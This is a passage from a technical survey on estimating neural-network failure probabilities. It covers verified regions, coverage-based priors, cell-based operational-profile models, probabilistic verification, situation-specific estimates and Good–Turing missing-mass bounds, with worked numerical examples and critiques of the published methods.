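Here $\lambda_{best}$ is the failure probability of the best network with the chosen architecture, and $\lambda_{Bayes}$ is that of the best classifier of any kind. The first term is the estimation error, which depends on training. The middle term is the approximation error, which depends on the architecture. The last term is the Bayes error, which remains because some inputs have no certain label, such as a blurred image whose content people may disagree about. If a network fails on 4% of inputs, the best network with its architecture on 3%, and the best classifier of any kind on 1%, then the estimation error is 1 percentage point, the approximation error is 2 and the Bayes error is 1.

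Zhao, Banks and colleagues think developers should aim to reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero. A network with neither error would be "possibly perfect" in a weaker sense, since it would fail only as often as the Bayes error makes unavoidable. But nobody can observe $\lambda_{best}$ or $\lambda_{Bayes}$ directly. Zhao, Banks and colleagues cite research suggesting that training can find a global optimum, but a network that fits its training data perfectly can still fail on new inputs. Splitting the error this way helps engineers see which activity should reduce which error, but it doesn't give a value for $\theta$ or $\epsilon$.

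The worked example derives such a belief from formal verification, in which a program proves that a network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. Suppose that all possible inputs lie on a line and are equally likely in use. Each verified input has a region around it where the network's answer cannot change. If the answer is right throughout every region, the network can fail only in the gaps between them, so its probability of failure $\lambda$ is at most $\epsilon$, the share of the line that the gaps occupy. The assessor may still doubt that the verification program is free of bugs, or that all inputs in a region have the same true label. If these assumptions hold with probability $\theta$, the assessor can believe with probability $\theta$ that $\lambda$ is at most $\epsilon$, which is the form of belief that the worst-case formula needs.

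Suppose 400 regions each cover 0.24% of the line without overlapping. Together they cover 96% of it, so $\epsilon$ is 0.04. With that belief alone, no amount of operation could justify a bound below 4%. For $\epsilon$ to be 0.00001, the regions would have to contain 99.999% of the inputs met in use.

This is much harder with more dimensions. If each region spans a tenth of the range in every dimension, ten regions cover a line, but a ten-dimensional space needs ten billion. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, so it would help to weight regions by how often they occur in use, as later cell-based models do.

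### What coverage would have to change

Zhao, Banks and colleagues name coverage-guided testing, along with formal verification, as a source of evidence for the prior, but give no example of how to use it. A verification result applies to every input in the verified region, but a neuron activated during testing may also be active on inputs that fail. A coverage score therefore cannot produce an $\epsilon$ in the same way. Using it to support the prior would require statistical evidence that networks tested to high coverage more often have a low failure probability.

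Suppose an assessor had records of 1,000 comparable networks, half of which were good, meaning they had a $\lambda$ of 0.00001 or less. Developers had reached 95% coverage on 60% of the good networks and 40% of the others. Of the 500 networks with high coverage, 300 are good, so a high score raises $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6. In the earlier example, this reduces the number of successes needed for 99% confidence from about 51,100 to 46,500. A high score would leave $\theta$ unchanged if high coverage were equally common in both groups, and would lower $\theta$ if high coverage were rarer among the good networks.

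More generally, if a piece of evidence is $L$ times as common among networks with $\lambda\le\epsilon$ as among the rest, it saves roughly

$$\frac{\ln L}{p-\epsilon}$$

successful tests. To raise $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.9, a high coverage score would have to be nine times as common among the good networks. An assessor who makes that change because coverage is high is treating the score as equivalent to about 24,400 failure-free operational tests.

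Coverage could instead change $\epsilon$, if the records showed that 90% of high-coverage networks had a $\lambda$ below some smaller value. In either case, the assessor needs reliable figures for $\lambda$ itself. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that a single network belongs in the good group takes about 300,000 operational inputs. The assessor would also need many networks, because with only 20 in each group, the difference between 60% and 40% would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

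The coverage experiments described earlier do not supply these records, because they measured outcomes such as adversarial examples and robustness rather than failure rates in use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues say it is an open challenge to quantify the link between $\lambda$ and development activities other than robustness verification. They expect this to require expert judgement and past experience, for instance a repository of networks developed in similar ways. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, also find it unclear how to measure what coverage metrics contribute to confidence in a safety argument.

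### Do expert priors hide the gap?

Without such records, an expert has to supply $\theta$, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. Rueß and Burton object more generally to quantified confidence in safety arguments. They note that several methods for combining evidence can give implausible results, and see no justification for relying on these methods without strong evidence that the numbers are trustworthy. As an alternative, they suggest estimating a probability of perfection from extreme scrutiny of the development process. That probability is $\theta$ with $\epsilon$ set to zero, so it needs the same kind of support.

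Zhao, Salako and colleagues argued in 2020 that the method is useful even when it gives a disappointing answer, because it reveals gaps between the evidence and the claim. Anyone who rejects the expert's $\theta$ can repeat the calculation with another value. After 26,600 successes in the earlier example, worst-case confidence is 99% if $\theta$ is 0.9, about 92% if it is 0.5 and 55% if it is 0.1. Readers could not do this with a bare statement that the network is safe because it has high coverage and a good record.

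That argument is convincing as long as the assessor publishes $\theta$ and $\epsilon$ along with the reasons for them. If a report gives only the final 99%, readers cannot tell how much of it came from operation and how much from the expert. Taking the worst prior does not protect against an inflated $\theta$ either, since every prior under consideration contains the same mistake. Salako and Muhammad list how best to obtain partial beliefs from diverse kinds of evidence as an open question, and suggest letting assessors give a range for each probability instead of a single number. An expert who could say only that $\theta$ was between 0.5 and 0.9 would then have to plan for 51,100 successes instead of 26,600.

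## Models that weight regions of the input space by how often they are used

The 2020 safety framework used verified regions to set a limit on the failure probability $\lambda$, but its worked example assumed that all inputs are equally likely in use. A year later, several of the same researchers dropped that assumption. Their reliability assessment model divides the input space into cells and estimates how often inputs fall in each cell and how often the network fails there. Zhao and colleagues introduced the model, and Dong and colleagues extended it to larger images and robots.

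### From cells to a failure probability

The model uses the same sum as the earlier example with 100 cells. With $Op_i$ for cell $i$'s share of use and $\lambda_i$ for its failure rate, the sum is

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The earlier example gave both factors, but an assessor of a real network has to estimate them. Dong and colleagues show how, using a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each belongs to one of two classes. The assessor does not know how the points are distributed. The task is to train a classifier and state an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next point.

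The assessor first divides the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. In the Siemens data, the closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart. Cells with sides of 0.004 are slightly too small to contain both, and 250 × 250 of them fill the square.

Next comes each cell's share of use, which the assessor can estimate from unlabelled data. Kernel density estimation places a small hill of probability on every data point and adds the hills up. In one dimension, with $n$ points $X_j$, a hill of shape $K$ and a width $h$, the estimated density is

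$$\widehat{Op}(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right)$$

Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives an estimate of $Op_i$. Repeating the calculation on resampled versions of the data shows how uncertain the estimate is.

To estimate $\lambda_i$, the assessor draws random inputs from the cell, runs the network on them and counts how often its answer differs from the cell's correct label. That label comes from any labelled data in the cell. If the cell has no data, the assessor uses the network's most common answer there as the label. If the cell contains data with different labels, the assessor assumes that the network always fails there.

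Finally, the assessor adds up the products and their variances:

$$E[\lambda]=\sum_i E[\lambda_i]\,E[Op_i]$$

$$V[\lambda]=\sum_i\Big(E[\lambda_i]^2\,V[Op_i]+E[Op_i]^2\,V[\lambda_i]+V[\lambda_i]\,V[Op_i]\Big)$$

A calculation with three cells shows how this works. Suppose the assessor runs 1,000 random tests in each.

| Cell | Share of use (standard deviation) | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share × failure rate | Variance, in millionths |
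|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.02) | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.25 (0.02) | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.05 (0.01) | 200 | 0.0100 | 4.42 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 | 5.57 |

The estimate of $\lambda$ is 1.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, which gives a 97.5% upper bound of 1.78%. A plain average of the three failure rates would be 7.0%, because it would give the rarely used cell C the same weight as the other two. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about how often inputs fall in cell C. Even unlimited testing inside the cells would lower the bound only to 1.71%, so the assessor would do better to collect more data on how often inputs fall in each cell.

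### A bound below the measured error rate

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the Siemens data and to two other artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimated $\lambda$ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
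| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

(The published table gives a variance for each estimate, but the bounds are consistent with those figures only if they are standard deviations.)

In the Siemens data, the weighted failure rate is higher than the plain average because the two classes meet near the middle of the square, where points are also most common.

The upper bounds seem too low. On the Siemens data, the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong, more than three times the bound, and on the sparse data the test error was nearly ten times the bound. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the networks' robustness, since small changes to a point seldom change the answer. But if the test points are a fair sample from the same distribution, the test error estimates $\lambda$ directly, and a method that gives a much lower figure has probably missed failures.

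### Six assumptions

Zhao and colleagues list the assumptions behind the calculation:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Errors in the estimates for different cells are independent | One mistaken method can bias many cells at once |
| A minimum distance separates inputs with different labels, and the data reveal it | More data can bring closer pairs |
| The data are a random sample from use | Developers often collect balanced data |
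| All inputs in a small enough cell share one label | Two classes may meet inside a cell |
| In every cell, the network does better than random guessing | The network may be wrong throughout a cell |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Real variations, such as lighting, follow patterns |

The bounds are so tight because errors in the 62,500 cells are assumed to be independent, and independent errors largely cancel. If the errors all went in the same direction, the standard deviation could be up to 250 times as large (250 is the square root of 62,500). Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify. In the Siemens example, however, dropping the assumption would raise the bound only to about 0.7%, so the assumption can't explain a test error of 1.8%.

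The labels of empty cells are a more likely cause, because the assessor infers them from the network's own outputs. Suppose cell C in the hand calculation contains no labelled data. In 1,000 tests the network gives one label 800 times and the other 200 times, and the assessor takes the majority label as correct. If the majority label is wrong, the network fails on 80% of the cell, and $\lambda$ is 4.3%, more than twice the upper bound. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the estimated failure rate there is zero, however many tests the assessor runs.

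This can't happen with two labels if the network beats random guessing in every cell, but that assumption excludes the worst failures. With ten labels, the assumption isn't sufficient. A network that is right on 20% of a cell does twice as well as guessing, but if it gives the same wrong label on the other 80%, that label wins the vote. Dong and colleagues recognise that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest looking for such regions or paying people to label inputs there.

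The minimum distance depends partly on how much data the assessor has. If two classes touch, collecting more points will keep producing closer pairs, so the cells will have to shrink. In the dense dataset, the minimum distance was only 0.002, and there were four times as many cells. Dong and colleagues recommend re-estimating the distance as new labelled data arrive.

The variance formula accounts for having little usage data, but not for having unrepresentative data. If cell C receives 10% of inputs instead of 5%, and cell A 65% instead of 70%, $\lambda$ is 2.3%, again above the upper bound of 1.78%. Dong and colleagues propose correcting unrepresentative data with expert knowledge, or estimating the profile from data collected once the system is running. Even with representative data, the estimate in the Siemens example smooths away differences in use between neighbouring cells, because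 the hills had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells.

### Moving to a latent space

For images, the number of cells becomes unmanageable, as it did for verified regions. Dividing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph into five ranges would give about $10^{2147}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a few numbers, and the other turns those numbers back into an image. The compressed numbers form a latent space, which had 8 dimensions for handwritten digits and 16 for photographs in ten classes, few enough to estimate a density.

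They then ranked the cells of the latent space by estimated use and tested the most used ones. They turned points in each of these cells back into images and measured how often small changes to the pixels led to a wrong answer. Testing the 170,000 cells for digits would take about 20 hours at 0.43 seconds per cell, and testing the 23,000 cells for photographs would take about 43 hours at 6.74 seconds per cell.

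| Images | Test error | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| Photographs | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

These estimates have no variances and therefore no upper bounds. This time they are higher than the test error, nearly three times as high for photographs. A plausible reason is the assumption that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. For an image, this means adding random noise to every pixel, and camera pictures don't usually vary that way. The autoencoder also blurs images, which may cause errors that the sharp originals would not.

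The latent space makes it easier to estimate use, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't reduce the number of cells to test, because the network still receives pixels. They suggest testing enough of the most used cells to account for, say, 99% of use and, to be cautious, assuming that the network always fails in the untested cells. The bound on the probability of failure would then be at least 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require the tested cells to account for at least 99.99% of use.

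Dong and colleagues instead tested small regions around $k$ randomly chosen data points and weighted the results by the estimated density $w_i$ at each point:

$$E[\lambda]=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,E[\lambda_i]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

This formula counts frequency twice if the data already reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose 90% of the images in use are common, 10% are rare, and the density is nine times as high for the common ones. If the network fails on every rare image and no others, $\lambda$ is 10%. A representative sample of 1,000 has 900 common images with a weight of 9 each and 100 rare images with a weight of 1 each, so the formula estimates $\lambda$ as 100/8,200, or 1.2%.

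Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from deliberately altered images. For photographs, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated $\lambda$. A developer who chose the network with the lower estimate would therefore get the one that makes nearly twice as many mistakes on unaltered photographs.

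Dong and colleagues also tested the method on two robots, both using YOLOv3, an object detector of practical size. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The autoencoder compressed each of its images from 196,608 values to eight. The other was a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. The estimates stabilised as they sampled more regions, so sampling error was shrinking. Checking that the estimates were correct would require counting each robot's errors on a large labelled sample from its missions. On the wheeled robot, adversarial training reduced average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a network less reliable overall.

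### Proving that a region is safe

Random tests inside a cell leave some doubt about the rest of it, and the label may be wrong. Probabilistic verification removes this doubt where it can prove that every output in a region is safe, or that every output is unsafe. This is the homogeneous-cell condition, which testing alone could not establish. A third group of regions remains undecided. If $H^u$ stands for the proved-unsafe regions and $H^?$ for the undecided ones, then

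$$\sum P(H^u)\ \le\ P(\text{unsafe output})\ \le\ \sum P(H^u)+\sum P(H^?)$$

Suppose the output of the toy network from earlier is unsafe whenever neuron D is active, which happens when $a+b>1.8$, and all inputs in the square are equally likely. If $a$ or $b$ is below 0.8, the sum cannot exceed 1.8, so that region, 96% of the square, is safe. Only the corner where both are above 0.8 remains undecided. Cutting that corner into four equal boxes settles two of them, and cutting each undecided box the same way settles half of the remaining area.

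| Stage | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Range for the unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner left whole | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% to 4% |
| Corner cut into four | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1% to 3% |
| Undecided boxes cut again | 97.5% | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% to 2.5% |

The true value is 2%. Each further round halves the undecided share and doubles the number of undecided boxes. The number of boxes needed grows quickly with the number of inputs, because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs passes through more boxes. With five inputs, halving the undecided share takes roughly 16 times as many boxes.

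*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by choosing the cuts more carefully. The program always works on the most probable undecided region. It samples inputs there to find roughly where the output changes from safe to unsafe, then cuts the region along that boundary using a regression tree, a simple method of splitting data into groups. An existing verifier, CROWN, checks each piece by enclosing the network's outputs between linear functions of the input. The program stops when the total probability of the undecided regions falls below a chosen threshold.

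This was up to ten times as fast as a basic method of repeated splitting. The benchmarks included a rocket-landing controller and ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, while an image classifier may have thousands of inputs and millions of weights.

The range is certain to contain the true probability if the inputs follow the stated distribution and the verifier is sound. Li and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, which follow a bell-shaped curve around a central value. This assumption suits sensor noise better than the full variety of situations an aircraft may meet. They also begin with a box that holds, for example, 99.999% of the probability. Inputs outside the box stay undecided, so the upper bound on the unsafe probability can't fall below 1 in 100,000.

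The method also requires "unsafe" to be defined as a set of inequalities that a program can check. Engineers can write such a definition for a controller's commands, but no set of inequalities determines whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

### Combining proofs with sampling

Undecided regions don't have to count as unsafe, since a tester can sample inputs from them. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine the two methods for ordinary programs. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs into regions by following the program's branches. It asks a solver to prove that the program always meets a condition in a region, or never does, and runs random tests where the solver can't decide. With confidence of at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated success rate is no greater than

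$$\varepsilon_{stat}+W_{open}+\beta$$

where $\varepsilon_{stat}$ is the sampling error weighted by each region's share of use, $W_{open}$ is the total share of regions that the tool has neither proved nor sampled, and $\beta$ is any error in calculating the shares.

In one example, a safety monitor can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens about once in 175 inputs. One call to the solver proves that all smaller inputs, which make up 99.4% of those seen in use, are safe. If the solver can't handle the remaining inputs, DiSE samples only those, so it runs no tests on inputs already known to be safe.

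The possible saving is large. By the zero-failure rule, a bound of one in a billion takes three billion tests at 95% confidence. If proofs cover all but a share $w$ of use, the failure rate inside that remainder can be as high as $10^{-9}/w$, so the tester needs only

$$n\ge\frac{3w}{10^{-9}}$$

failure-free tests there. If $w$ is one in 1,000, three million tests are enough, and if $w$ is one in a million, 3,000 are. The proved share of use is a coverage score of a kind, and unlike neuron coverage it enters the bound directly.

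DiSE's intervals also remain valid if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results, though they are somewhat wider as a result. Stopping this way with the fixed-length tests described earlier makes their actual confidence level lower than the stated one.

Ray and Thakkar tested the tool on 126 small programs from a software verification contest. It found the exact rate for 59 of them, compared with 51 for a method that used only proofs. The median half-width of its intervals was 0.003, compared with 0.043 for proofs alone and 0.0005 for sampling alone. Sampling gave narrow intervals because the rate was close to zero in many of the programs, but it never gave an exact answer. Of the 601 programs in the contest collection, 147 were excluded because they exceeded the time limit and 158 because they used features that DiSE doesn't support.

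The guarantee holds for a known distribution with independent inputs. The contest programs had no record of real use, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 99, with small numbers the most common. They did not test a neural network. In principle, a verifier such as CROWN could replace their solver, because the theorem requires only sound proofs. But for a network that processes photographs, today's verifiers would probably leave $w$ close to 1, which would eliminate the saving.

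### Writing down the operating conditions

All these calculations need a distribution of inputs. Wiesbrock proposes that customers and testers agree on one explicitly by adding probabilities to a structured description of the operational design domain. The description lists the things that can appear in a scene and the values their properties can take. For a railway, it includes track, signals, crossings, stations and weather.

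The modeller gives the probability of each value separately, for instance that 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight, because there are too many combinations to specify a probability for each. The modeller also adds rules about how the values depend on one another, such as that high-speed lines tend to have gentle curves and that snow falls only when it is cold. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that has the stated probabilities and follows the rules as closely as possible.

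Each combination of values is a cell. Wiesbrock recommends dividing cells until the network's failure rate is probably the same for all samples from a given cell, but acknowledges that testers can hardly do this systematically. Testers can draw scenes from the model at random or use it to reweight existing test results. For random scenes, Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests:

$$n\ge\left(\frac{z_\alpha\,s+z_\beta\,s_0}{p_0-p}\right)^{2}$$

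Here $p_0$ is the highest acceptable failure probability and $p$ is the lower value that the developer expects. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is $s=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at the expected rate and $s_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ at the limit. The chance of rejecting a network that fails at rate $p$ is $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting one that fails at rate $p_0$ is $\beta$. A standard normal variable exceeds $z_\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ with probability $\beta$. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the network fails half as often. With $\alpha$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 5%, the tester needs about 200,000 scenes. The zero-failure test needs 29,956 inputs, but this network would pass it only 22% of the time.

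The result is a statistical guarantee about scenes drawn from the model. It does not cover errors in the model or differences between simulated and real pictures. A research project used an early version to generate scenes for testing an object detector on railways. Wiesbrock reports no failure rate for the detector, however, and names a thorough test on a concrete AI system as the next step.

A weighted average can also conceal an unacceptable result for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, though the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group separately.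 Showing that the detector meets it with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests per group under the zero-failure rule.

### Estimating performance by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep separate estimates for each situation, such as rain at night, and also combine them according to how often each situation occurs. If the network has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, the estimated success rate and the uncertainty $u$ are

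$$E=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives the same estimate. When the current situation is uncertain, the system divides each new result among the possible situations by their probabilities. If it gives rain a probability of 80%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

In a simulation with eight situations, the estimates approached the true failure rates over 5,000 trials. Herd and colleagues then tested YOLOv12-Large, an object detector, on 10,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset and measured its recall, the share of people in the images whom it detected.

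| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

Only 22 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so they hardly affect the overall recall of 65%, and the 95% interval for their own recall is wide, from about 10% to 44%. The interval should probably be wider still, because several people can appear in the same picture, but its upper end is far below 65%. If 10% of the people a car encountered were in such fog, and the detector found the rest at the overall rate, its recall would fall to about 61%.

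Combining the estimates for each situation gives the same recall for people as pooling all the images, but with 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues conclude that pooling can understate the uncertainty. This criticism is fair if the car will drive in a different mix of conditions from the dataset's. But for the dataset's mix, the earlier results on stratified sampling show that dividing a sample into groups adds no uncertainty about the overall rate. Much of the increase must therefore come from how the method combines its estimates.

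Wrong weather labels can do more damage. Suppose 5% of the results from clear days are labelled as fog at dawn or dusk. By the formulas above, estimated recall in fog rises from 25% to 61%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to about 0.008, so the estimate becomes badly wrong but looks about ten times more certain. Herd and colleagues also found in their own experiments that small amounts of mislabelled data visibly raised the estimate for fog.

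CUBICS, unlike DiSE and Wiesbrock's model, has results on a neural network of practical size. It gives an estimate with a measure of uncertainty, not a guaranteed bound, and the estimate applies to the mix of situations in the data. It also assumes that the failure rate is constant within a situation, although a nearby pedestrian in full view is easier to detect than a distant one behind a parked car. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but ten conditions with three values each already make 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test images.

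A situation that nobody has listed gets no weight, however finely the input space is divided. If 1% of driving takes place in unlisted situations and the detector fails in all of them, the true failure probability is about one percentage point higher than the one calculated from the listed situations.

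## Estimating the probability of behaviour not yet seen in testing

An assessor can use a sample to estimate roughly what share of a system's use consists of situations that nobody has listed, even though they can't weight those situations individually. If many kinds of behaviour have appeared only once, others probably haven't appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate uses this to quantify the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

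### Counting the kinds seen once

If $f_1$ kinds have each appeared exactly once in $n$ independent observations, the estimate of the missing mass is

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a tester runs a program 1,000 times and sees 12 kinds of behaviour exactly once each. The estimate is 12/1,000, so about 1.2% of further runs should show a new kind of behaviour.

To see why this works, take out one run at a time and check whether its kind appears among the other 999. It is missing only if that run was the sole example of its kind, which is true for 12 of the 1,000 runs. Each run therefore serves as a small trial of whether one more run brings something new. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average values of the estimate and of the missing mass $M$ are

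$$E[\hat M]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad E[M]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds exist or what the unseen ones are like.

The earlier bound on $\lambda$ for homogeneous cells depends on the total probability of the cells that no test has reached. The Good–Turing estimator calculates an estimate of that total from the sample.

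### Software testing as species discovery

Fuzzing is the automated generation of test inputs, often by making random changes to sample files. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rain forest. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its path through the program corresponds to the animal's species. He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a library that reads JPEG images, and it found no crashes.

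| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated missing mass | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last two rows show that coverage and probability can differ widely. After 12 hours the fuzzer seemed to have missed over a fifth of the paths, but the probability that its next input would follow any of them was only about seven in a million.

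The missing mass bounds the chance that the next input triggers an undiscovered error only if such an error would count as a new species. Böhme met this condition for memory errors by running a tool that detects them and treating a crash as a different species from a normal run on the same path. The bound might not cover an error that made the library silently decode an image in the wrong colours, because the error could lie on a path that the fuzzer had already taken. The bound also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, in the proportions in which it generates them.

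If the inputs had been independent draws from a fixed distribution, the zero-failure rule would have put the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash at about 5 in 100 million, given no crash in 63.6 million runs. That is roughly 150 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. Good–Turing is more useful when running the system takes little effort but checking its output takes a lot. A tester could run a million unlabelled inputs and have a person check one of each kind, as long as all inputs of a kind succeed or fail together.

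When testers count statements or blocks of code instead of whole paths, one run can reach many of them for the first time. The formula then estimates the average number of new items per run, which can exceed one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which 100 runs leave 1,021 items seen exactly once, for an estimate of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such item. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate becomes 3%.

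The corrected estimate was tested with a fuzzer that draws its inputs from a fixed distribution. In one 24-hour session on the font library FreeType, 425 items appeared exactly once, but in only 59 runs. When the fuzzer continued for the same number of inputs, 58 runs reached something new, close to the 59 predicted by the corrected estimate. But most new code contains no bug, so on four programs with real bugs, even the corrected estimate was about 40 to 350 times the observed chance of finding a new bug.

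### Sampling users instead of a fuzzer's inputs

A fuzzer may constantly trigger a defect that no user would meet, or almost never trigger one on the sign-in screen. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release. Each report is an observation and each distinct defect is a kind. A defect that many users meet produces many reports, so the sample reflects the operational profile without anyone having to specify it.

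They checked the estimate on simulated populations whose true missing mass they knew. One had 20 equally likely defects.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Trials in which the estimate was at or above the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The estimate is called an upper bound because its average is never below the average true value. With 25 reports, it was below the true value in 47% of trials, whereas a 95% confidence bound would be too low in at most 5%.

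Even the 89% in the last row overstates how well the estimate works. In about 89% of those trials, all 20 defects had already appeared, so the true value was zero and no estimate could be too low. If one defect is still missing, the true value is 5%, and the estimate reaches 5% only if at least five of the others have appeared exactly once, which almost never happens with 100 reports. The estimate was therefore nearly always too low in the trials where a defect was still missing.

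The simulated users encounter a defect every time, so these percentages are shares of defect reports, not of all uses. Suppose 10,000 sessions produce 25 reports, and seven defects are reported exactly once. The chance that the next report concerns a new defect is about 28%, but the chance that the next session encounters a new defect is about 0.07%. A developer who records only failures can't calculate the second figure.

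Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also argue that the estimate covers defects hidden behind other defects, since a user must get past the first to reach the second. This argument fails once developers repair a common defect. A crash at sign-in that stops 300 of 1,000 users adds nothing to the count of defects seen once, but after the repair, all 300 could run into another defect that the crash had hidden. A repaired version therefore needs a new sample, as in operational testing.

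### Turning the estimate into a confidence bound

An assessor can get a real confidence bound by adding a margin for chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate, for the least favourable distribution, is between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error larger than $t$ is at most the mean squared error divided by $t^2$. With confidence $1-\alpha$, the missing mass is therefore no greater than

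$$\frac{f_1}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{0.618}{\alpha\,n}}$$

For the 1,000 runs in which 12 kinds of behaviour appeared only once, the estimate is 1.2%. The margin at 95% confidence is 11.1 percentage points, which gives an upper bound of 12.3%. For the 25 reports with an estimate of 29%, the upper bound is over 99%, which is practically uninformative.

Other inequalities give smaller margins at high confidence. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a margin of $(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ln(4/\alpha)/n}$, which also holds for every distribution. At 99% confidence and 1,000 runs, this is 18.7 percentage points, compared with 24.9 from Chebyshev's inequality.

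Both margins shrink only with the square root of the sample size. Reducing the Chebyshev margin to 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 12 million runs, whereas bounding the failure probability at 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 checked runs under the zero-failure rule. The error is often much smaller than the worst case, but relying on that requires an assumption about how common the rare kinds are. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without such an assumption, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass need not approach 1 as the sample grows.

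### What counts as a kind of behaviour in a neural network

Activation patterns in a neural network correspond to execution paths, but they are hard to use as kinds because nearly every real input has its own pattern. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) counted the patterns that occur when trained networks process standard sets of digits and photographs. The redundancy ratio, defined as $(n-m)/n$ when $n$ images produce $m$ different patterns, was close to zero for almost all the networks, except very small ones.

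If the redundancy ratio is $R$, at least a fraction $1-2R$ of the images have a pattern that no other image shares. For 10,000 images with a ratio of 0.1%, the Good–Turing estimate is therefore at least 99.8%. Even if the network labelled all 10,000 correctly, the bound would allow it to fail on nearly all other images. He et al. also fed random noise to small digit-recognition networks and found a ratio above 0.8, so fewer than 20% of the noise images had a unique pattern. By this measure, testing would appear to cover random noise far more thoroughly than real images.

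Counting single neurons has the opposite problem. If inputs to the toy network from earlier are spread evenly over the square, neurons A, B and C are each active on half of them and D on 2%. After 1,000 inputs, even D has probably fired about 20 times. No neuron has fired exactly once, so the estimated chance of activating a new one is zero. The network could still fail on every input where $a>b$, which is half of all inputs.

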